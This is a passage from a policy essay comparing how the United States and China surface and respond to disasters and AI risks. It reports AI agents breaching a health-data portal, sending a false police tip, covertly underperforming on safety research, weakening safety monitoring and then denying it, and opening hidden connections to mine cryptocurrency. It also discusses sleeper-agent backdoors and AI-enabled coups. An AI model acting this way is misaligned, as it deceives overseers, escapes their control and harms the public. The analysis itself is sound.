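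On 3 January 2020, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about the virus in a private chat group. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that he could not release information until higher authorities allowed it. By the time the government acknowledged on 20 January that the virus spread between people, seven million people had left the city.

In *Effect of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to Contain COVID-19 in China* (2020), Shengjie Lai and colleagues modelled the epidemic within China and estimated that the same restrictions would have prevented 66% of cases if they had started one week earlier, and 95% if three weeks earlier. Concealment doesn't account for the whole delay, since doctors were unsure what the new disease was, but officials wasted at least a week.

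Once the Chinese government accepted the danger of the coronavirus, it locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, almost overnight. Few other governments could have done that. The United States had more warning but used it poorly. In February 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadlier than flu, while telling the public that it was much like flu. The recording came out in September. American doctors could and did contradict the president on television every day, yet more than a million Americans eventually died.

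### Death ceilings and night lights

Anyone can pick disasters to suit an argument. Some economists have instead looked for signs of concealment across whole sets of official figures.

In 2004 China began to give provinces "death ceilings", yearly limits on accidental deaths that were meant to make local officials take safety seriously. Officials in a province that exceeded its ceiling risked losing promotion. Raymond Fisman, an economist at Boston University, explained the programme in the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared reported deaths with the ceilings. Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so if the reports were honest, about as many totals should fall just above the ceiling as just below it. Fisman and Wang found that the number of totals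 dropped sharply right above the ceiling. Some officials probably adjusted the count, because even if those close to the limit worked harder on safety towards the end of the year, they could hardly have controlled accidents so precisely.

The ceilings may still have saved lives. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones. The gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting targets. Hidden deaths could explain part of that difference, but some of it probably reflects better safety.

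Luis Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, tested another kind of official figure, GDP growth, against satellite measurements of light at night. Growing economies give off more light, and the measurements don't depend on government reports. Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 to estimate how much reported growth usually accompanies a given increase in light. Autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase, even after he allowed for differences in wealth and economic structure. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

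Governments exaggerated more where they had more reason to or faced weaker constraints. Martinez also told the Harris School of Public Policy, in *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, that autocracies inflate figures for public investment and government spending but not for trade, because their trading partners can check those. This fits the idea that outside checks keep officials honest. A developer's internal safety tests are more like public investment figures than trade figures, since no foreign government has its own record of the results.

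His 35% is an average for autocracies, but *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), by Wei Chen and colleagues, studies China directly. Local officials had overstated their output to meet targets. Statisticians in Beijing knew this and corrected for it, but after 2008 their corrections became too small. The paper estimates that national growth in the years to 2016 was nearly two percentage points a year lower than the official rate. Even China's leaders, who had the power to demand information, were working from poor numbers.

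American statisticians have come under similar pressure. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics a few hours after it published weak employment figures. The bureau continued to publish weak figures afterwards, but its staff now know that its head can be dismissed after such a report.

### Safer mines and safer aircraft

Concealment has not stopped China from making its coal mines much safer. Official deaths fell from more than 7,000 in 2002 to 931 in 2014, according to Green's *China claims coal mine deaths down to record low*, though Green adds that doubts remain about the count. Concealment alone can't easily explain a fall this large, because if the true number had stayed at 7,000, officials would have had to hide more than six of every seven deaths in 2014. The government had also closed thousands of small, dangerous mines. Mining deaths fell a further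 6.1% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China reports fewer coal mining accidents, fatalities in 2025* (2025).

China's broader figures are harder to believe. *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (Jiang, 2026) reports an official total of just over 18,000 workplace deaths among roughly 730 million workers. That is about 2.5 deaths per 100,000 workers, lower than the American rate of a little over 3. The two governments define a workplace death differently, but China has so many more miners and builders that it would be surprising if its workplaces were really safer.

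In May 2026 a gas explosion killed 82 people at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi province, China's worst mining accident in over a decade. The mine had been on an official list of disaster-prone mines since 2024, according to ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026). Zhang's *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account* (2026) reports that the county's Party chief had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion. Officials therefore knew the mine was dangerous but did too little about it.

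The state reacted strongly afterwards. Investigators opened cases against the Party chief and the province's top mine-safety official. Inspectors visited other mines, and national coal output in June was 9.7% lower than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026).

Smaller accidents are easier to hide. In October 2026 a Shanxi court sentenced 41 people over 48 accidents that killed 54 people at iron mines in one county between 2006 and 2022. China Daily's *Shanxi court sentences 41 people over fatal mine accidents* (2026) reports that contractors had failed to report some of the accidents, which delayed rescues, and that one mine owner had paid more than 8.6 million yuan in bribes. A week later, investigators in Yunnan province found that two department heads had agreed to give the time of a fatal collapse at an illegal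 mine as 4:30 a.m. instead of 2:30. Police had taken an emergency call about the collapse at 2:58, according to China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026).

Both stories come from official inquiries and a state newspaper, so the Chinese system does expose some cover-ups. But the Shanxi accidents killed about one person each and went on for sixteen years. Early warnings about AI will usually be more like those accidents than like Liushenyu, and a model's misbehavior in a test that hurts nobody is easier to conceal than a miner's death.

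Chinese aviation has a better record, and crashes are hard to hide. No Chinese airliner had a fatal crash between August 2010 and March 2022. James Fallows's *China Airborne* (2012) describes how Boeing and American regulators helped Chinese officials build a modern safety system. In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, China was the first country to ground the aircraft. The United States did so two days later. Boeing had told pilots little about the software that caused both crashes, a serious concealment by an American company under an American regulator.

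But when a China Eastern jet dived into a hillside in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, Chinese investigators released only brief updates, and three years later they had still not published a final report. China has learned most from accidents where its leaders wanted fewer of them and outsiders could see whether the number fell. Foreign manufacturers and investigators have a recognised role after an air crash, but there is no equivalent arrangement for AI.

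### Near-accidents in the American nuclear forces

American openness is weakest in the armed forces, which matters if advanced AI becomes a military secret. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used declassified files and interviews to study nuclear safety in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one case, on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the signal for fighters to take off. The pilots thought war had begun, and their nuclear-armed aircraft were already moving when an officer drove towards them, flashing his lights to stop them.

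Sagan compared two theories. According to one, well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology almost without accidents because they build in backups and learn from mistakes. According to the other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, serious accidents are bound to happen in systems so complicated and tightly connected that nobody can foresee how failures will combine. Sagan had expected the first theory to fit the nuclear forces better, but his evidence favoured Perrow's, partly because people did not learn from mistakes as they should have. Officers who might be blamed for a near-accident had good reason to leave it out of their reports, and their commanders could treat the absence of an explosion as proof that the safeguards worked.

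Voters and judges cannot correct mistakes they have never heard of. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Newspapers covered the crash. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion, but the public did not see that document until 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

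China has published nothing comparable about its own nuclear forces, so outsiders can't tell whether they did better or worse than American forces. The American system eventually let Sagan and Schlosser find the truth, but finding it thirty or fifty years late would be useless with AI. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal that Washington take over AI development, because the programme would come under the same secrecy that surrounded the near-accidents. Researchers would need security clearances, and telling a newspaper about a dangerous model could become a crime.

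### How the AI incidents of 2026 came out

American developers are still private companies, and in 2026 they told the public a good deal about their failures, often late. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

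Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's staff marked the tip as spam, so it probably did no harm. But Fortune reported that the police considered the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

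These delays could occur because a company knows about an incident and takes months to admit it, or because it doesn't notice the incident. Freedom of the press helps with the first problem but does little about the second. In November OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. OpenAI could not have warned anyone until its staff found out.

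American law seems to have forced little of this into the open. The incidents that developers must report under California's SB 53 are mostly deaths, injuries and serious deception of the developer by its own model, so a false tip in a spam folder falls far short. Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October may come closer. According to ABC News, OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. Even the reports that SB 53 requires go to state officials in confidence, and the officials will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Privacy laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify people of a breach, but it cannot do so if it does not know that an AI agent got in.

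Most of what the public knows about incidents therefore comes from what companies choose to publish. Companies decide the date and the wording, and outsiders can't tell which incidents they left out. But companies also know that an employee, a foreign government or a police department might disclose an incident first, and a company that expects a leak has a good reason to publish its own account before that happens.

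Employees supplied the most serious warning of the autumn. On 24 November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, those models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. No law required anyone to tell the public. The public found out because employees talked to a journalist, and the companies answered her questions and did not call the police.

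### Who is allowed to warn

The law gives those employees only limited protection. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private employer can often dismiss someone for speaking to the press. SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a suitable manager. It does not mention journalists, so people who speak to Axios probably can't rely on it. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI workers nationwide.

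Companies have also used contracts to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand within days. Aschenbrenner has said that OpenAI dismissed him partly because he sent its board a memo about poor security. The company denied that the memo was the reason. He was still free to publish *Situational Awareness* two months after his dismissal.

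Chinese law gives whistleblowers more than the "essentially no protections" that Hannah Kelley describes in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. The Work Safety Law lets anyone report a hazard, and officials pay rewards for useful tips. Since September 2025, a revised law on infectious diseases has protected people who report a suspected outbreak in good faith but turn out to be wrong. That protection might have helped Li Wenliang if he had gone to the authorities.

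But these laws protect people who report to officials, while those who go to the public instead can be imprisoned. Zhao Lianhai's son became ill in 2008 after drinking contaminated milk powder, and Zhao organised other parents to demand compensation. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for disturbing public order. An AI engineer whose warning officials ignored could not safely make it public.

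A group of scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences added a whistleblower clause to its model AI law in March 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. The model law is a draft with no official status. The clause would require developers to set up internal reporting channels and government departments to open their own, and it would forbid retaliation. It specifically covers people who reveal that a company has distorted the results of a security assessment.

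The authorities also allow general warnings. In June 2026 Global Times (2026) published an article on how to avoid a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. In it, a scholar at a state think tank called on leading AI companies to issue standard safety reports and on officials to establish quickly who is responsible after a major accident. But writing about the danger in general is much safer for a writer than saying that a particular Chinese company has lost control of a particular model.

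### Why silence in China is weak evidence

A few incidents at Chinese developers have become public. The clearest is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by researchers linked to Alibaba about an AI agent called ROME. When a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers, the researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, then traced the traffic to the agent. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The researchers published this voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their cases.

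Outsiders found other problems at Chinese developers. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats open to the internet. Kimi K3 got around its restrictions in a test run by the British government, not by its developer, Moonshot. But no Chinese developer is known to have published anything like OpenAI's list of 19 cases, and no group of employees has told a Chinese newspaper that their company's models are too dangerous to release.

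Hearing of no serious incidents in China is only weak evidence that there were none. Suppose each serious incident there has a 10% chance of becoming public. If ten took place in a year, there would still be a 35% chance of hearing about none of them (0.9 to the tenth power). If none took place, silence would be certain, so hearing nothing raises the odds of no incidents relative to ten by a factor of only about three. Someone who already had good reason to expect incidents should still expect them.

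Silence isn't evidence of a cover-up either. Chinese developers have less computing power and somewhat weaker models, so they may have had fewer serious incidents. Foreign journalists also follow them less closely, and a detailed account in a Chinese technical paper can go unnoticed abroad. Officials might also know more than the public does, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. The Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI at a session in April 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. Such systems can fail, as the good reporting system in Wuhan's hospitals did, but if these work, China's leaders could learn of a dangerous model quickly while everyone else hears nothing.

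The larger number of known American incidents partly reflects how many people are able to reveal them, so it doesn't show that American developers are more careless. For the same reason, counts of reported incidents can't test Drexel and Kelley's claim that a disaster is more likely to start in China.

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba let people download the weights of many of their models, so researchers anywhere can test them, and Chinese officials can't easily control what they find. Martinez could similarly check official growth figures against satellite images. The leading American developers keep their best models closed, so outsiders can test them only on the developers' terms. But researchers can't learn from a downloaded model what happened while it was being trained, or whether its developer has a more dangerous one that it never released.

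## Whether leaders have reason to be careful

Warning leaders about a danger helps only if they want to act on the warning. Stopping a dangerous training run costs money, delays useful products and may let a rival catch up. Defenders of the third premise say that elections give American leaders a reason to stop anyway, because a president whose government lets AI harm the public will lose votes. Defenders of China's system say the Communist Party has a stronger reason, because it could lose power permanently. Both arguments rely on leaders' self-interest rather than their good character.

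### The supporters a leader needs

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues assumed that every leader, elected or not, mainly wants to stay in office. They used "selectorate" for everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and "winning coalition" for the supporters the leader needs to stay in power. An American president's winning coalition is tens of millions of voters. Outsiders can only guess at Xi Jinping's. The Party has about 100 million members, but his coalition probably consists of a few thousand senior officials and generals at most.

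Leaders can keep supporters loyal with private rewards, such as jobs, contracts and freedom to take bribes. They can also provide public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. As the coalition grows, each supporter's share of the private rewards shrinks, but the value of a public good to each supporter stays the same. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that leaders with large coalitions will provide public goods and leaders with small ones will rely on private rewards.

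Protection from AI accidents is a public good, since a government can't protect its supporters from a runaway system without protecting everyone else too. In a hypothetical example, a government could spend $1 billion on testing advanced AI, which would give each resident extra safety worth $30. A leader who needs 40 million supporters could instead give them $25 each, but those supporters would prefer the testing. A leader who needs only 10,000 supporters could give them $100,000 each, and they would all prefer the money.

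The result changes if the danger could bring down the regime. Suppose each of those 10,000 supporters has a position worth $10 million to them and would lose it in an AI disaster. If testing makes the disaster one percentage point less likely, it is worth $100,000 to each of them, as much as the bribe. If testing reduces the risk by more than that, they should prefer it to the bribe. Selectorate theory predicts that autocrats will neglect dangers that fall mainly on other people, but it is consistent with an autocrat taking great care over a danger to the regime.

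Alejandro Quiroz Flores and Alastair Smith tested a related prediction in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (2013) and found that a high death toll made elected leaders more likely to lose office but had much less effect on autocrats' survival in office. But Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone showed in 2008 that many of the original book's statistical results disappeared once they controlled properly for other features of democracy. Coalition size may therefore matter less than elections, courts and a free press taken together. That hardly affects a comparison of the United States and China, which differ in all of these.

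### What voters punish

Voters punish leaders more reliably for visible harm than for taking risks. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with presidential election results by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Similarly, a president who halted an AI training run would be blamed for the cost and get no credit for any disaster this prevented.

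Short terms make this worse. A president can take a risk that brings benefits before the next election and leave the consequences to a successor. President Trump cannot run again, so voters can punish him only through his party.

Money can also outweigh public opinion. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A developer may stand to gain billions from a weak rule and will hire lobbyists to get it, while a voter who would be slightly safer under a strict rule has little reason even to write to a senator.

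### What the public wants

Americans want more caution than their government has shown. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most supporters of each party said too quickly, and about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI cannot use their votes to punish the party that handles it worse.

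The best comparison with China comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 each in China and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. Each proposal aimed to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, came from the government or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers assigned these features at random, so they could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

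Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. That was about four times the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, but excluding them barely changed the results.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement that AI needs regulation (1 to 7) | 5.40 | 5.59 |
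| Safety or innovation? | Safety, clearly | Leaning towards safety |
| Government or companies? | Government | Government, by the widest margin of the seven |
| National or international rules? | No clear preference | National |

Chinese respondents' preference for safety narrowly missed statistical significance. If Chinese people had no preference, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The result was significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the weights that adjust the sample to match the population. The Chinese public therefore probably prefers safety too, but less strongly. None of the proposals concerned halting a dangerous system, so the survey is only indirect evidence of what either public would want in an emergency.

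Across the whole sample, highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else. This comparison was not part of the original plan, but it matters for selectorate theory because small winning coalitions tend to consist of such people.

Lundgren and Tallberg judged that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and self-regulation, matched public preferences less well than either Chinese or European policy did, even among Americans. This too is awkward for the theory, because the government with the large coalition was ignoring the public more than the government with the small one. The most likely explanation is that few Americans had chosen a candidate because of AI, so politicians could disregard their views with little risk of losing votes. In November 2026 politicians had some reason to think this was changing.

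### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

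Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, while Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. So people who profit from AI helped pay for both sides.

Well over a quarter of the $79 million went to one contest, the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

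The networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the cryptocurrency and AI industries together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races supported losing candidates.

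These losses don't prove that AI money puts voters off. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and most of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. The money spent on lost races wasn't necessarily wasted, either. White thinks much of the crypto committees' influence comes from legislators' fear of facing them, and Leading the Future, which ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, was trying to create the same fear.

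Voters cared about AI, but mostly about data centres. In CBS News exit polls (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*), over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster who found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote. Both findings can be true because people can care about an issue and still put the cost of living first.

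Opponents of data centres also won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, all harms that people can see or expect soon. A local ban may push a data centre into the next county without making any model safer, though enough bans could slow training nationally.

The result quickly changed what senators talked about. In a letter published on 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper told the two candidates for Senate majority leader that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the next presidential election (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He named AI safety as one of three priorities and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people. Four days later one of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, proposed compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies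 (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

Turning this into law will be much harder. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration. Even with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, the most Hickenlooper thought they might hold, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republicans and two-thirds of the House. Chuck Schumer, the other candidate for majority leader, said in December that Democrats would begin with stock trading, healthcare and tariffs, according to the headline of Associated Press' *Schumer tells AP Democratic majority will start with bills on stock trading* (2026).

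Elections give Americans a way to push their government towards safety that Chinese citizens do not have, but a president can defy the voters. In November 2006 voters angry about the Iraq War gave Congress to the Democrats, and two months later President Bush announced that he would send over 20,000 more troops. If Trump vetoes the new Congress's bills, voters' pressure may produce no federal law until 2029, which could be too late if AI keeps improving at its present speed.

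### What the Party is afraid of

The Party has a reason to be careful with AI even though it does not answer to voters. It has spent decades suppressing any organisation that could act without its permission. In April 1999 about 10,000 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, gathered without warning outside the leaders' compound in Beijing, and the Party banned the movement within three months. An AI system that could organise people or command weapons without the Party's orders ought to alarm its leaders far more.

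Some statements by Chinese leaders suggest that they see reason to be careful with AI. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. At the Politburo's session on AI in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for it to be safe, reliable and controllable.

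The official account of that session gave much more space to making China self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. The word "controllable" is also ambiguous, because in Chinese technology policy it often describes systems that foreigners cannot cut off. Xi asked officials to speed up and to be careful, but did not say which should come first when the two conflicted.

Chinese experts have been more explicit than the leaders. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements about such risks from both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, who helped design China's internet censorship, warned that AI systems might harm people to protect their own existence. But Wasil and Durgin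 looked only for statements that acknowledged the risks, so their collection doesn't show how common the worry was. Few of the Chinese speakers they quoted held high political office.

TC260's 2024 standard for chatbots reflects both of the Party's fears. It requires developers to test for subversive content. It also warns them about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, but it sets no test for these abilities.

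### Targets, rivals and mistaken leaders

Local officials get clearer instructions about growth. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Cities and provinces compete for AI companies with subsidies and cheap computing power. In July, Xi had asked whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, but his concern was waste.

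Researchers disagree about how much economic growth helps an official's career. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders with faster-growing economies were more likely to win promotion. Victor Shih and colleagues found in 2012 that connections to senior leaders mattered more. In either case, an official gains little by delaying a local company because of an accident that may never happen. Beijing could add AI safety to officials' targets, as it did with accidental deaths, but it would need an indicator it could track before a disaster occurred.

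The Party's wish to survive can also be a reason to hurry. Its leaders teach that foreign powers humiliated China in the nineteenth century because it was technologically backward. They may think that falling behind the American military endangers the regime more than a disobedient model does. MattJ's argument that autocrats fear a superintelligence as an adversary assumes they consider it more dangerous than the United States.

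They could also judge wrongly, and selectorate theory helps to explain why nobody could then overrule them. When a leader needs only a small coalition and can draw it from a large pool, each supporter is easy to replace and unlikely to be in the next leader's coalition. Supporters therefore stay loyal even when they can see that a policy is failing.

The worst example is the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise China rapidly. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign, and most of the deaths in the resulting famine came afterwards. The Communist Party stayed in power throughout the famine, which many historians estimate killed around 30 million people, though estimates vary widely.

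China's leaders can still change course under pressure. Xi kept strict COVID lockdowns through most of 2022 and dropped them within weeks of street protests that November. But he had not prepared for the change, and many old people still lacked booster doses. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 1.9 million more people than usual died in the two months after the lockdowns ended.

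The Party's fear of losing power protects the public only from events that would also hurt the Party. An AI system that took over weapons or power grids would hurt both, and the Party may have a stronger motive than an American president to prevent that. An accident that killed several hundred people in a distant province would threaten the Party much less. AI surveillance harms the people it watches but makes the regime safer, so the Party has good reason to build more of it.

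American leaders have a similar bias, since they worry most about harm that voters will notice before the next election. But an opposition party gains by exposing a president's mistakes, and China has no opposition party. A Chinese leader who learned that a model had nearly escaped would have strong reasons to fix the problem, but also strong reasons to keep it secret, because admitting it would embarrass the Party.

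## Whether the institutions would survive powerful AI

When a judge rules against a president, officials usually comply because they expect colleagues, voters and soldiers to side with the judge. The fourth premise of the case for American stewardship is that judges could still restrain a president in this way once AI systems could do the officials' and soldiers' jobs. No government has run on such systems, so nobody has direct evidence. The best guides are what has happened when people have refused orders and how weaker AI has changed policing.

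### People who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Within three hours, 190 legislators had got inside and voted unanimously to cancel the decree. The constitution obliged Yoon to accept the vote, but his soldiers could have prevented it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

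Refusing orders achieves much less when few people do it. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, other commanders took troops into the city, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) that constitutions help people to resist together because they set limits that everyone can see. Chinese officers lacked the kind of limit that South Korean soldiers had, because the Chinese army's first duty was to the Party, whose leaders had given the order.

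Rulers have also needed their subjects' money. Charles I of England summoned Parliament in 1640, after eleven years without one, because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries rich in oil tend to be less democratic, and suggested that their rulers escape public pressure partly because they need fewer taxes. Other researchers dispute the size of this effect. If AI systems in a few hundred datacentres produced most of a country's wealth, its government might need its citizens as little as an oil state does. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil in 1969, probably because its parliament and courts were already strong, which is some reason to hope that the United States would too.

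*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) raises the same worry as Amodei, that a would-be dictator with AI would no longer need willing soldiers and officials. It adds that workers in the wider economy can also resist a coup today, which makes one less profitable, and that loyal AI workers would make their resistance less of an obstacle too.

### How a few people could seize power

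*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines the risk that company executives, as well as heads of state and military commanders, could use AI to seize power. It describes three mechanisms: AI workers loyal to one person, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A president who wanted an openly loyal AI army would need Congress to pay for it and private developers to build it. American officers swear to support the Constitution, so somebody would probably object to a specification that put the president's orders above it. The president could ask for something less blatant, such as systems that obey every order the White House's lawyers call lawful. One company might refuse, but when Anthropic refused two military uses of its models, the Pentagon soon found another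 supplier.

In China the same request would cause far less trouble. The army already serves the Party, and Xi already chairs the commission that commands it, so a robot soldier loyal to that commission would fit the existing system. Xi may also prefer machines because he has little trust in his generals. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, amid accusations of corruption and disloyalty. Other Party leaders would have the most reason to object, because an army loyal to one man would threaten them first.

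Hidden loyalties need fewer accomplices. An executive, an engineer or a spy could train a model to work normally for its users while secretly serving somebody else, and the model might pass this loyalty on to successors it helped train. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret aim. Three teams discovered it, but the fourth, the only one without access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

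The head of an AI company might find it easier to plant a hidden loyalty in a model in the United States than in China, because the best American models are closed and officials supervise developers less. In China, the state is more likely than a company head to do this, and courts and newspapers there would probably not expose it. Outside researchers can download many Chinese models and examine their weights, but they usually can't examine the training data.

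Exclusive access is a greater danger in the United States for now, because the strongest systems are there. A few executives, or a president who had taken over their companies, could plan a coup or break into military computers using a model that nobody else had. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have already described internal models far stronger than the public ones. Competition among the leading American developers makes it harder for any of them to get far ahead, but the government-led programme that Aschenbrenner predicts could end that competition. If China took the lead, officials could restrict the best model to a few ministries with little public debate.

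A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who used AI to seize power would also make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the systems with the coup and could not easily have people monitor them. If the commenter is right, guarding against coups also gives some protection against loss of control.

### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

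Developers could try to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI systems in sensitive government jobs should serve their users loyally but never break important laws for them. They contrast these law-following systems with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get their users into trouble. Fear of prison or a lawsuit can deter a human official from breaking the law, but an AI system has no such fear for itself.

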